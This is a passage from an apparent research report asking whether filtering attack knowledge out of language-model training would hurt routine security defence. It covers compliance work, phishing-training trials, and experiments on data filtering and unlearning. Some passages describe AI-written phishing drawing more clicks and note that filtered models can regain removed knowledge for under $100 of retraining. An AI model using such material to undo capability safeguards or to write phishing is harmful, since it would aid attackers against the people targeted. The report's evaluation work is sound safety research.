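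Likelihood is harder to rate. Published figures, such as Verizon's on how intruders get in, provide a starting point at level 1. Adjusting them to this company is level 2, because it means judging how an attacker would get from a clerk's computer to the payroll database and which existing measures would hinder them. A model behind a narrow filter could help with this, but one behind a broad filter would tend to return the industry average with a plausible explanation. That mistake would then affect which controls the company adopts, since the choice is based on the ratings.

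Some published work supplies part of the missing knowledge. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use, and a published table links those techniques to NIST controls. *SMSI* (2026) uses that table as its standard of correctness when it suggests controls for a system. Looking up a technique in the table is level 0. But the earlier step is to identify which techniques a software flaw enables, and *SMSI* treats the result as a hypothesis that someone has to check against the system's design.

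Building such a table is specialist work. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) links attack techniques to tasks that protect the software supply chain, and it combines four methods because mapping is subjective. One method follows chains of existing mappings through other frameworks. Another asks a language model whether a given task mitigates a given technique, which is a level 2 question. An example is whether a signed statement about how software was made helps against a malicious program posing as a legitimate one. Scarfone and colleagues warn that the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C, so a chain can end in a link that nobody would have made directly. *Closing the Chain* (2025), which uses the same approach, found few pairs that were equivalent in both directions.

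Revising a policy after a break-in raises the same difficulty. *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping* (2026) observes that most automated compliance tools compare documents with other documents, but it starts from evidence of the incident. A person or model has to work out from that evidence what the intruder did before identifying which rule should have prevented it.

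### Rules that require an attack

A few rules go further and require an organisation to have its own systems attacked as a test. The best known is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Authorities select firms, largely for their importance to the financial system, and those firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The testers use the methods of real attackers who could plausibly target the firm, and they attack the live systems that support its critical functions. A test can also cover the firm's suppliers.

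The administrative part of such a test needs little knowledge of attacks. The firm identifies its critical functions, gets the authority to approve the scope, checks the testers' qualifications and insurance, and later sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. An attack-free model could draft most of these documents. Working out who might attack the firm, and how, is level 2. Carrying out the attack is level 3, and so is deciding during it whether the next step might bring down a payment system. Planning the repairs is also level 2, because a repair that blocks only the testers' exact route may leave a similar one open.

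One sentence in a regulation can create months of work for specialists, although writing it into a company's policy takes no knowledge of attacks. The same is true of the penetration testing control in the NIST catalogue. Firms outside the selected group have lighter duties under DORA, such as scanning for known vulnerabilities, for which a tool supplies much of the knowledge.

### Compliance on paper

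Critics of compliance work object that an organisation can satisfy every requirement on paper and protect nothing. This objection applies to the gap analyses above. Saha and Shukla state that their verdicts concern what the documents cover, not whether anyone follows them. A company could copy all 1,007 control statements into its policy, add names and dates, and score very well. Language models make this easier, since they can write a convincing set of policies for practices that don't exist in an afternoon.

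Automating the evidence does not remove the problem. When Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues tried to fool their own program, it accepted evidence that someone had merely declared. If the IT manager enters "4 reviews", the program records four reviews, whether or not they took place.

A written rule makes the failure detectable. If the policy requires department heads to check accounts every quarter, an auditor can ask for the year's four records, pick ten people who left last year and see whether their accounts still work. Without the rule, the auditor has nothing to compare the accounts with and nobody to hold responsible. Evidence from outside the organisation also helps. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues also applied their program to an independent scanner's results for Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring project. Eight of ten controls passed, and the other two revealed real gaps: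 known vulnerabilities in software the project depends on, and releases without a digital signature.

The documents aren't empty if somebody makes the checks, but the rules may be the wrong ones. An auditor can confirm at level 0 that the payroll company performed all four reviews and closed every abandoned account. An intruder who has stolen a current employee's password would still get in, because the review correctly found that the employee needs access.

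## User awareness: teaching staff to recognise and report deception

An intruder can often get an employee's password by asking for it. In phishing, an attacker sends a message that seems to come from a bank, a colleague or the IT department to persuade someone to enter a password, open a harmful file or send money. Employers train staff to resist phishing, partly because they have to. According to *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), US health-privacy rules require security awareness training and ISO/IEC 27001 calls for it.

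### Explanations, exercises and fake attacks

The simplest training material explains the warning signs and how to report a suspicious message. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned nine signs from a short module. Some signs, such as threatening language or a request for a bank account number, need only level 1 knowledge. Others are level 2 because the trainee learns how a disguise works, such as a file name with two endings that hides a program. The ninth sign was bad grammar, although the study's own emails contained little of it because plausible workplace phishing is often well written. Knowing how to report a message is level 0 knowledge.

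Trainers need to know more to run exercises. In a tabletop exercise, a group talks through an invented incident while a facilitator adds complications. A facilitator usually needs only level 1 for office staff, who need to practise whom to call and what to stop doing. IT staff will ask what the intruder could reach next, so their facilitator needs level 2.

Many employers also send their staff fake phishing messages without warning and record who clicks. These messages use the same false sender and pretext as an attacker's, but the employer has approved them and the link leads to a different page. Anthropic lists awareness training as benign, but a model that writes these messages is also writing phishing that an attacker could use.

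Filtering would not remove this ordinary writing skill. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a field experiment with 7,741 participants in which personalised, AI-written phishing drew 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing. Each message cost about $0.03, and the researchers ran only simple models on their own machines. A developer who wants to withhold this ability needs refusals or classifier blocks. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 do not cover fraud and social engineering without malware, though Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some activities outside their scope.

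The employer also has an easier job than the attacker because it can set the email filter to let the message through. Getting past the filter can take an attacker level 3 knowledge. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes how UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, set its filter this way for a trial. When its staff got the setting wrong for two groups, the filter quarantined nearly all of those groups' messages.

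### A fifteen-minute lesson on payment fraud

The tricks used against staff vary by department. For *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns* (2025), Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric interviewed 16 employees of a multinational company and surveyed 93 people in human resources and accounting at nine organisations. Human resources staff reported job applications containing malware and messages from people posing as executives. Accounting staff reported invoice fraud, stolen passwords and ransomware. Many found their training too generic and wanted short, scenario-based sessions, ideally every quarter.

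The plan below is for the accounts team of a building company.

| Minutes | Activity | Level | What a sample message would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Explain the fraud: a criminal poses as a supplier and diverts the next payment | 1 | Little |
| 2–6 | Read a request to change a supplier's bank details and discuss what makes it believable | 2 | A lot, because a good fake looks like routine correspondence |
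| 6–10 | Practise the company's rule: phone the supplier on the number already in the accounts system, then get a colleague's approval | 0 | Nothing |
| 10–14 | Tabletop: at 4.50 on a Friday the team finds that it paid £48,000 to the wrong account that morning. Who phones the bank? | 1 | Some, because dated emails give the team facts to work from |
| 14–15 | Show where to report a suspicious message or a mistake, and promise not to punish anyone who owns up | 0 | Nothing |

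The second activity is level 2 because the criminal may have broken into the supplier's real mailbox and joined an existing conversation. Then the sender's address and invoice number are correct, but the phone number in the signature may be the criminal's. A trainer who doesn't know this, or a model behind a broad filter, might tell the team to check the address, and the team would then approve the payment. The phone rule would still catch the fraud because it doesn't depend on what the message looks like.

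*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey study of AI-written phishing, supports teaching staff to treat personal details in a message as claims to verify. The study recommends this practice, and its participants found the most personalised messages more convincing than the least personalised.

### Getting samples from outside the model

A trainer can usually find a sample without asking a model to write one. The obvious source is the messages staff have reported, once the trainer has removed names and account numbers and disabled the links. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built around this idea. A detection program checks an email submitted by a user, and a language model uses the results to choose a lesson from a ready-made library.

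The software in *TrainShield* (2026) also starts from a real event. When it detects, for example, that someone is visiting a phishing page with suspicious hyphens in its address, it passes that fact to a language model, which writes a lesson and a quiz. In both systems the detector supplies much of the level 2 knowledge, so an attack-free model could probably do the language model's part.

A company that receives few reports can use a vendor's library, as UC San Diego Health and the company that Rozema and Davis studied did, or a research collection such as *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*.

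Reported messages probably under-represent the most carefully targeted attacks. In the *Engineered Persuasion* survey, people who did not intend to click were less likely to report a message, rather than delete it, the more personalised it was. Simulated messages could fill this gap. For example, one written for a building company could name its actual cement supplier. Writing such a message takes facts about the company more than knowledge of attacks.

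### Trials of phishing training

Ho and colleagues analysed one of the strongest trials of phishing training. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing message a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and either general or based on the message the person had just received. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

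Across the ten messages in the trial, an average of 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 11.9% to 12.2% of the trained groups. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but small compared with the differences between messages. A notice about Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Training pages that showed people the exact message they had fallen for did no better overall than general ones, which weakens the case for having a model produce realistic samples. The hospital's compulsory annual course did not seem to help, since people who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

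One reason is that few people read the training pages. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive session were about 19% less likely to fail later tests, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

A reduction of this size does not stop a mass attack. Suppose a criminal sends 100 employees a message that fools 10% of untrained staff and 8.3% of trained staff. If all 100 are trained and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.917¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The chance is about the same if none of them are trained.

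Rozema and Davis found no significant benefit in a later trial at a US financial technology firm. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees to lecture videos, videos plus interactive exercises, or no training, and later sent each person one simulated message. 10.5% of trained staff clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained staff. But the untrained group had only 462 people, because the firm needed most employees to train for compliance, so the margin of error on the difference is nearly three percentage points either way. That is too wide to rule out a benefit like the one at UC San Diego Health.

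Training after a click may do harm. In the company trial described in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 people in the group with voluntary training clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the group without it. The trial did not test compulsory training.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 19,341 university employees and 17 simulated campaigns from 2016 to 2020. People who had clicked on one message had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page also raised the chance of another click, by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This increase largely disappeared when the page urged people to report such messages, or used emotional appeals or simple rules of thumb. It grew slightly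 when the page showed an annotated copy of the email. The employees were not randomly assigned to different pages, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the trials.

If the comparisons hold, the most useful part of the page was the reporting instruction, which takes only level 0 knowledge of attacks, while annotating an email's tricks can take level 2. Similarly, according to Ho and colleagues' summary of *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), people who received only a warning about the consequences of failing again did as well as people who received training. Reminding staff that phishing exists may account for much of the benefit of training.

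Vendors report far larger effects. Davison (2026), in *Security awareness training can curb phishing*, repeats a claim by the training company KnowBe4 that African organisations can reduce susceptibility to phishing by 79% in a year. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health. A before-and-after figure like this is hard to interpret without an untrained group for comparison, because an employer can lower its click rate by sending test messages that are easier to spot.

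### Tests of AI-written training

In *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training*, Greco, Desolda and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, to write complete courses, including the sample emails. Across two experiments, 480 online participants were better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones after taking a course than before. Tailoring the course to a participant's personality had no measurable benefit, and a longer course helped slightly. Everyone took some version of the course, so practice at sorting emails could explain part of the improvement.

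Qu and colleagues included an untrained group, but their pilot had only 51 students. Those who used the AI coach averaged 93% on a 25-question quiz, compared with 85% for those who took a commercial course and 82% for those with no training. On average, the coached students answered about three more questions correctly than the untrained students.

Both studies tested people soon after the lesson, when they knew they were looking for phishing. Earlier training also did well under those conditions but much worse at work. Better-written lessons would not prevent that drop if employees close the page within ten seconds.

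### Reporting

A stronger argument for training is that one employee who reports a message quickly can protect everyone else, because the security team can then delete it from other inboxes. In Rozema and Davis's trial, half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. For 9 of the 17 messages that drew both reports and clicks, the first report came before the first click. The typical lead was about half an hour, so the team would need to act quickly or automate the deletion.

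It is less clear that training increases reporting. Trained staff reported 9.7% of messages and untrained staff 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An interim poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, showed a 37% increase in reporting with interactive training, but in the full results the increase was about 11% and not statistically significant.

Reporting seems to be a habit. In Hydari and colleagues' data, people who had reported one message reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. An employer may therefore get more from making reporting easy and thanking those who report than from another lesson on warning signs. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks. The analysis recommends measuring reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks. More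 reports also mean more false alarms, which take up the IT team's time.

### Spending the effort on technical measures

Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures. One is a password manager that fills in a password only at the correct web address, so it will not automatically enter the password on a convincing copy of the sign-in page. Another is multi-factor authentication (MFA) with a hardware key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to sign in. Setting these up is level 0 work, like hardening a server.

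Many employers could still do this. *'The gap was not the awareness'* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly one in four security professionals said MFA was optional at their company, and 44% said an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year.

These measures do not stop payment fraud at the building company, because the criminal doesn't need a password when an authorised accountant sends the money. The company could set its payment software to hold any change of bank details until a second person approves it, but somebody still has to phone the supplier to check the change. Training is more valuable here because it teaches a specific procedure instead of general suspicion. None of the trials tested this kind of training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

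An attack-free model could write nearly all of the building company's lesson, and with a narrow filter it could still explain hijacked mailboxes. With a broad filter, a specialist should check that explanation and any exercise for IT staff. The course might reduce clicks on phishing links by a percentage point or two, or not at all, and a course from an unfiltered model would probably do no better. The attack-free model could likely provide more protection by helping an administrator make MFA compulsory.

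## What filtering experiments show about knowledge close to the removed topic

An attack-free model is useful for routine defence only if the filter leaves its knowledge of servers, permissions and updates intact. Most of the relevant experiments come from other fields, where researchers have filtered out text on biology, medicine and weapons, and the sequences of viral proteins. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* left out research papers on cybersecurity, and two studies from October 2026 removed cyber knowledge from models that had already learned it. None of these three tested a model on hardening a server or scheduling an update, so any conclusion about routine security work rests partly on analogy.

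### How a filter decides what to remove

When a filter drops every document that scores above a threshold, lowering the threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pages on security, of which 1,000 explain how to carry out an attack. A high threshold might remove 600 of those pages and 100 harmless ones, while a lower threshold might remove 900 attack pages and 1,500 harmless ones. Most of the pages removed at the lower threshold would be harmless, even though the filter kept five out of every six harmless pages.

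O'Brien and colleagues measured something like this in biology. They drew a list of suspect terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. They flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In one version of the filter, a classifier then checked the flagged documents from the final phase and classified nearly half of them as harmless, so only 4.96% of all documents in that phase were removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, so a second check of this kind needs little computing power.

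A classifier can do well in tests and still make a poor filter. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by Claude, so the correct labels were known. The best classifier, a large model with written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on examples had 0.94. But when the researchers used the large model to double-check the small one's choices, the resulting filter slightly raised knowledge of weapons instead of reducing it. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer may therefore have to train a model on filtered data to find out what effect a filter has.

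Filtering individual tokens removes less harmless text than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in them. A few sentences in an otherwise harmless document can evidently teach a model something, and a document filter can prevent this only by removing the whole document. A token filter marks the unwanted words. Training then either keeps them in the text without teaching the model to predict them, or replaces them with a placeholder. Such a filter could remove a hardening guide's explanation of how an attack works and keep the command that checks the setting.

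### What happened to neighbouring subjects

Four studies compared filtered models with unfiltered ones and tested a subject close to the one they removed.

| Study | Material removed | Effect on the target | Neighbour tested | Effect on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | Chemistry and biology | No significant drop at the chosen threshold |
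| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on dual-use biology | Fell to chance when the test did not show the possible answers together | School and college biology | Minor effects on general tests as a group |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text | About chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Biology | No noticeable drop on multiple-choice questions |
| *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | Viral proteins | Worse at predicting viral sequences and the effects of mutations | Non-viral proteins | Almost no change |

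Models still did well in subjects close to the removed topic, but the studies differ in how strong this evidence is. Chen and colleagues removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing on weapons questions, so their filter was mild. When they made it stricter, chemistry and biology suffered most. They could choose a threshold that spared both subjects because they were willing to leave a good deal of weapons knowledge in place.

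Rathi and Radford removed much more. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much less training computation an unfiltered model needed to perform as well. On medical text, it needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the largest token-filtered model and about one-thirtieth to match the largest document-filtered model. They also removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens in a series of models with 521 million parameters, and token filtering kept its advantage over document filtering throughout.

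The largest filtered models' answers to common health questions were ten times less likely to be correct than the unfiltered model's, but these models followed ordinary instructions about as well. The biology result is less certain than it looks because the researchers found their smaller models too weak to take multiple-choice tests at all, and a modest loss in a model of 1.8 billion parameters would be hard to detect.

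The models in O'Brien and colleagues' study were larger, at 6.9 billion parameters, and learned from 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately because a developer would want to keep that knowledge. They reported that filtering caused no apparent overall degradation, but this covers only subjects outside biology. They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test of hazardous biology, close to the score of about 50% at which they stopped training their unfiltered models. To fix this, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version that presents each answer separately. A test of security knowledge would need the same precautions.

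The protein study shows the cleanest separation between the removed topic and nearby knowledge. Its models, of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Filtering changed their prediction error on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats, a unit of error per predicted item. In the models with 650 million parameters, the gap on viral proteins was 0.36 to 0.44 nats. But the researchers knew exactly what to remove because a public database records which organism each protein comes from, and no comparable database exists for sentences about hacking.

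These filters differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text. The protein models recovered almost completely with about $80 of computing time, and the protein researchers estimate that undoing the language models' filter would cost less than $100, given suitable data. An employer with a legitimate need could presumably retrain a filtered model just as cheaply, although the protein models lost a little of their non-viral knowledge when they regained the viral knowledge.

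### Leaving out security papers

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* comes closest to the attack-free model. Its main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of educational web text, computer code and general scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each of four special subjects. One of these was cybersecurity, represented by research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The researchers trained five filtered models, each on data that included at most one of the special subjects.

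They measured the result with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the unfiltered model needed to predict the text as well as the filtered model does ÷ the unfiltered model's full training

A ratio of 0.6 on a type of text means that the filtered model predicts that text only as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through training. The filtered models averaged 0.99 on the general text, so leaving out the special subjects did almost no harm there.

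This is mildly reassuring for administrators, whose work depends on general technical knowledge. But the experiment removed whole collections of papers and left in any security material in the web text or code. It therefore didn't test the hard part of filtering, separating attack from defence on the same page. It also removed too much, because the papers on networking and defensive methods went too. The researchers measured only how well a model predicts text, which they acknowledge may not give a complete picture.

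In a smaller version of the experiment, which used models with 400 million parameters, filtering may have hurt performance on general text. A model trained without any of the four subjects had a compute ratio of 0.92 on general text. When the researchers hid half the labels, so that half of the specialist text got past the filter, the ratio was 0.99. They think training on specialist text probably helps with general text. The missing labels also weakened the filter, which left a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to remove.

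The paper's own method did better, with 0.60. The module for each special subject learns mainly from that subject's text, and switching the module off removes most of the knowledge. Unlabelled text also seems to end up largely in the right module, because the module has already begun to specialise.

### Removing cyber knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning has a longer record in computer security than filtering. The 2024 paper that introduced the WMDP test also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, which retrains a few layers of a finished model so that hazardous text produces a meaningless internal signal, while other text produces nearly the same signal as before. Researchers can use the test's cyber section to compare old and new methods.

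Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied RMU to three recent open-weight models. On one of them, Qwen3.5, the cyber score fell from 57.6% to 27.5%, not far above guessing. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 82.4% to 81.8%, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 85.8% to 76.9%. After further training on general instructions, the cyber score rose back to 40.6%.

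The small drop on MMLU does not rule out serious damage to knowledge close to the removed topic. The test covers 57 subjects, including computer security. If the score on that subject alone fell by 30 points and all subjects counted equally, the average would fall by about half a point.

Jin and colleagues' own method shows how an average can hide such damage. It works on models that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers add new experts, train the router to send hazardous text to them, and then delete them. They then apply RMU lightly to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains. On Qwen3.5, this reduced the cyber score to 28.2%. The score was 27.3% after the same further training, so the removal lasted. The developer can also keep a copy with the extra experts for trusted users.

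The lasting removal lowered accuracy mostly in biology and health. Ten subjects in these fields make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in the score. On another model, Intern-S2, accuracy in these subjects was 68.2% after the new method and 85.8% after RMU alone. In all other subjects, the two methods' scores were within a point of each other. RMU had suppressed the answers to the hazardous questions and left the surrounding biology in place, which may be part of the reason the hazardous knowledge returned so easily.

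General knowledge declined less in the cyber tests, where MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points across the three models. But one model, Gemma 4, dropped from 71.4% to 53.6% on school maths before further training brought it back to 69.9%. School maths has no obvious link to hacking, so a developer who tested only security and general knowledge could miss this kind of damage.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes a gentler method that explicitly protects knowledge close to the removed topic. Ronchetti observes that defensive and offensive security share vocabulary and much of a model's internal processing. The method records internal signals while the model handles harmless questions that resemble the hazardous ones, then changes the model only in directions that those signals hardly use. Across four small models, the harmless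 questions used an average of only 8% of the available directions in the edited layers, which left most directions free to change.

The models kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the matched harmless questions. But one version of the method reduced the WMDP cyber score only from 41.1% to 39.1% on one model and from 38.4% to 31.5% on another. A second version cut harmful answers on paired questions from 22.5% to 3.9% in one model, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in another. The approach that took the most care to preserve related knowledge therefore also left much of the cyber knowledge in place, though the methods, models and tests are too different for a direct comparison with Jin and colleagues' results.

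Unlearning results probably overstate how much filtering damages knowledge close to the removed topic. Unlearning has to separate that knowledge from the topic after the model has mixed them together, while filtering acts before they mix.

### Claude Opus 4.7

During training, Anthropic tried to selectively reduce the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model released in April 2026. The attempt shows that a leading developer considered this worth trying, but it is weak evidence about filtering, because "during training" could mean removing text before pretraining, unlearning afterwards, or leaving hacking exercises out of the later stages.

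Measuring how much defensive skill Opus 4.7 lost through the attempted reduction would require a second Opus 4.7, identical except for the reduction, and a test of both models with refusals and classifier blocks switched off. Comparing its test scores with those of another Claude model would not be enough. If Opus 4.7 did worse at finding vulnerabilities, the difference might come from its size or some other change in training. Even if it did equally well at configuring servers, it might have done better without the reduction.

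### Whether the results carry over to security

Attack and defence are discussed on the same page, as in hardening guides and patch notices, more often than viruses and other organisms appear in the same database entry. Even token filtering may struggle to separate them, because a command that scans a network looks the same whether an administrator or an intruder types it. In medicine, a drug name or a symptom is a strong clue that the text is medical.

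Thousands of manuals, tutorials and forum answers explain routine tasks such as restarting a service or changing a file's owner, and most never mention attacks. A filter could wrongly remove many of these pages, and a model could still learn the tasks from the rest. At level 0, the main risk is probably losing knowledge of settings and products that few pages cover, but an administrator can often supply the manual for those.

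A broad filter does target Level 2 knowledge, however, and the experiments suggest that a strict filter can considerably weaken the targeted knowledge in a model. The model would then do worse on the exceptions that need Level 2 knowledge, even if the filter made no mistakes.

The loss may not be obvious to the person using the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* also includes a small test of its method on children's stories filtered by topic. In one story, a boy hears a strange whirring noise outside before dawn. A model trained on stories about aliens continued with a spaceship. A model trained without them wrote just as fluently about a dancing broomstick and a little robot, and gave no sign that anything was missing. An administrator who asks a broadly filtered model to compare two safeguards could get a similarly smooth answer that overlooks the relevant attack.

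The protein study is weak evidence that a capable model could work out some of the missing knowledge. In the two largest models, filtering did more damage to predictions of whether a mutated virus would thrive than to predictions of whether a viral protein would hold together, which presumably depend more on rules that apply to all proteins. Similarly, a model that understands how programs handle memory could infer why a certain error is dangerous, but not which file types criminals used last year.

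Larger size seems to make such rebuilding harder, at least in these experiments. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject grew with scale in both Rathi and Radford's experiments and the modular study, which tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. The modular study suggests that larger unfiltered models learn more detail that general text can't supply. But its tests measured how well models predict specialist text. A much larger model that can write code, run it and study the result has ways of recovering knowledge that were unavailable to the models in these experiments.

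### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether filtering harms routine defence, a developer could train four models that differ only in their training text. The first would train on all the text, the second on text passed through a narrow filter, and the third on text passed through a broad filter. For the fourth, the developer would remove as much text as the broad filter does, but choose it at random from technical pages unrelated to attacks. This control would separate the effect of losing attack knowledge from the effect of losing technical text in general. All four models should train on the same number of tokens, with other text replacing whatever is removed, as in the studies by Chen and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues.

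*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets a precedent for comparing narrow and broad filters. Its weak filter removed only encyclopedia-style articles classified as biology, while its strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. A security filter would have to separate passages within the same document, so people would need to label passages by level. They could start with the 28,637 samples in *RedSage*'s hand-picked collection, which are already sorted by type. They would also need to label ordinary web pages, because synthetic examples badly misled Chen and colleagues.

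The test should score the routine part of each task separately from an exception that calls for level 2 knowledge.

| Task | Routine part | Exception | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Apply a benchmark to a server and keep its backup running | Choose between two restrictions on the backup's key | A scanner and a trial run; attacks on both options in a laboratory |
| Access control | Write a policy from a description of each person's work | Find two permissions that together let a support worker delete files | A solver; a known answer |
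| Patching | Match notices to machines and set deadlines | Suggest a stopgap when an update breaks an add-in | A correct schedule; an attempt at the attack with the stopgap in place |
| Compliance | Match the requirements of two standards | Judge whether a substitute measure protects equally well | Experts who don't know which model gave the answer |
| Staff training | Write a procedure for checking new bank details | Explain what a criminal can fake from a supplier's real mailbox | The same experts |

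Each model should attempt every item twice, once from memory and once with the documents a worker would normally have. It should also take a test of attack skills, to confirm that the filters worked. The losses could be small, so the test may need many items. If the unfiltered model gets 90% right, detecting a fall to 85% takes about 700 items per model by the usual statistical standards, and detecting a fall to 88% takes about 3,800. Giving all the models the same items would reduce these numbers somewhat.

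If routine tasks need only levels 0 and 1, the narrow filter should not noticeably lower scores on either the routine parts or the exceptions. The broad filter should lower scores on the exceptions but leave scores on the routine parts level with the random control. If the routine scores fell below the control, it would mean either that the filter removed material on ordinary administration along with the attacks, or that the work depends on attack knowledge in ways a list of steps doesn't reveal. Supplying the documents would help distinguish these explanations. If the broad filter did not lower scores on the exceptions, the test of attack skills would show whether it had failed to remove attack knowledge.

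The models would have to be large enough to do the work. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold a conversation or use tools, and the best performer in the server-hardening experiment had about 120 billion parameters. Training four models of that size would be expensive. A cheaper design would train one model with two removable modules, one for level 2 text and one for level 3. With both modules on, it would represent the unfiltered model. Switching off level 3 would imitate the narrow filter, and switching off both would imitate the broad one. In the modular study, this approach gave results close to those of real filtering at one-fifth of the training cost. It isn't yet known whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the developer would still need to check the results against a few smaller models trained on filtered data.

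## How much of defensive demand is of this kind

Most steps in the five cases need only level 0 or level 1 knowledge, but cases about malware analysis or searching for a hidden intruder would have given a different result. A developer considering a filter needs to know how common each kind of work is, and no source measures this directly. Job adverts, surveys of missing skills, the questions security staff ask language models, and the incidents that basic measures prevent each give part of the answer, and each is biased in a different way.

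### Job adverts

CyberSeek (2025) counted 514,359 US listings between May 2024 and April 2025 for dedicated security jobs and related technical jobs that demand a lot of security skill. CyberSeek is a joint project of NICE (a US government programme), Lightcast (a data company) and CompTIA (a training body). It labels each listing with one or more categories from NICE's framework of security work.

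| Category | Typical work | Listings | Share of all listings | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and Governance | Policy, compliance, training, management | 355,590 | 69% | 28% |
| Implementation and Operation | Running systems and networks | 335,993 | 65% | 26% |
| Design and Development | Secure software and system design | 331,644 | 64% | 26% |
| Protection and Defense | Monitoring, incident response, analysis of threats and vulnerabilities | 238,516 | 46% | 19% |
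| Investigation | Cybercrime cases and digital evidence | 19,525 | 4% | 2% |

The five categories add up to about 1.28 million, or two and a half labels per listing. CyberSeek warns against adding the figures because one job can belong to several categories. The last two categories contain most of the work that needs level 2 or level 3 knowledge, and one of them, Protection and Defense, appears on 46% of the listings. Together the two account for only 20% of the labels, so counting labels could make the other 80% of security work look routine.

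Between 46% and 50% of listings have the Protection and Defense label, the Investigation label or both, depending on how much the two overlap, so about half have neither. The labels don't separate routine from specialist work exactly. A job with neither label may involve designing a secure system, which can require level 2 knowledge, and a job that includes some incident response may consist mainly of looking after firewalls.

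Job titles seem to be much clearer evidence. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* analyses 2024 adverts for core security roles, those in which security is the main job. Of the 11,784 adverts with a recognised title, 28% were for security analysts, 26% for security engineers, 22% for security managers, 8% for consultants and 2%, or about 240, for penetration testers.

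Some jobs require knowledge of attacks even though their titles don't mention them, so the 98% figure doesn't show that 98% of the work needs no such knowledge. A "security analyst" may check compliance records or investigate break-ins. The second kind usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and investigates alerts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes one SOC where first-tier analysts do basic malware analysis and senior analysts reverse-engineer malware and hunt for intruders, though none of their titles mentions attacks.

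The skills listed in the same UK adverts are more mixed than the job titles. Of 32,370 adverts, 20% mention vulnerabilities, 15% incident response and 13% threat intelligence. On the more administrative side, 19% mention auditing, 16% the ISO/IEC 27001 standard and 13% firewalls. As with CyberSeek's figures, these percentages can't be turned into shares of demand, because one advert can mention several of these skills.

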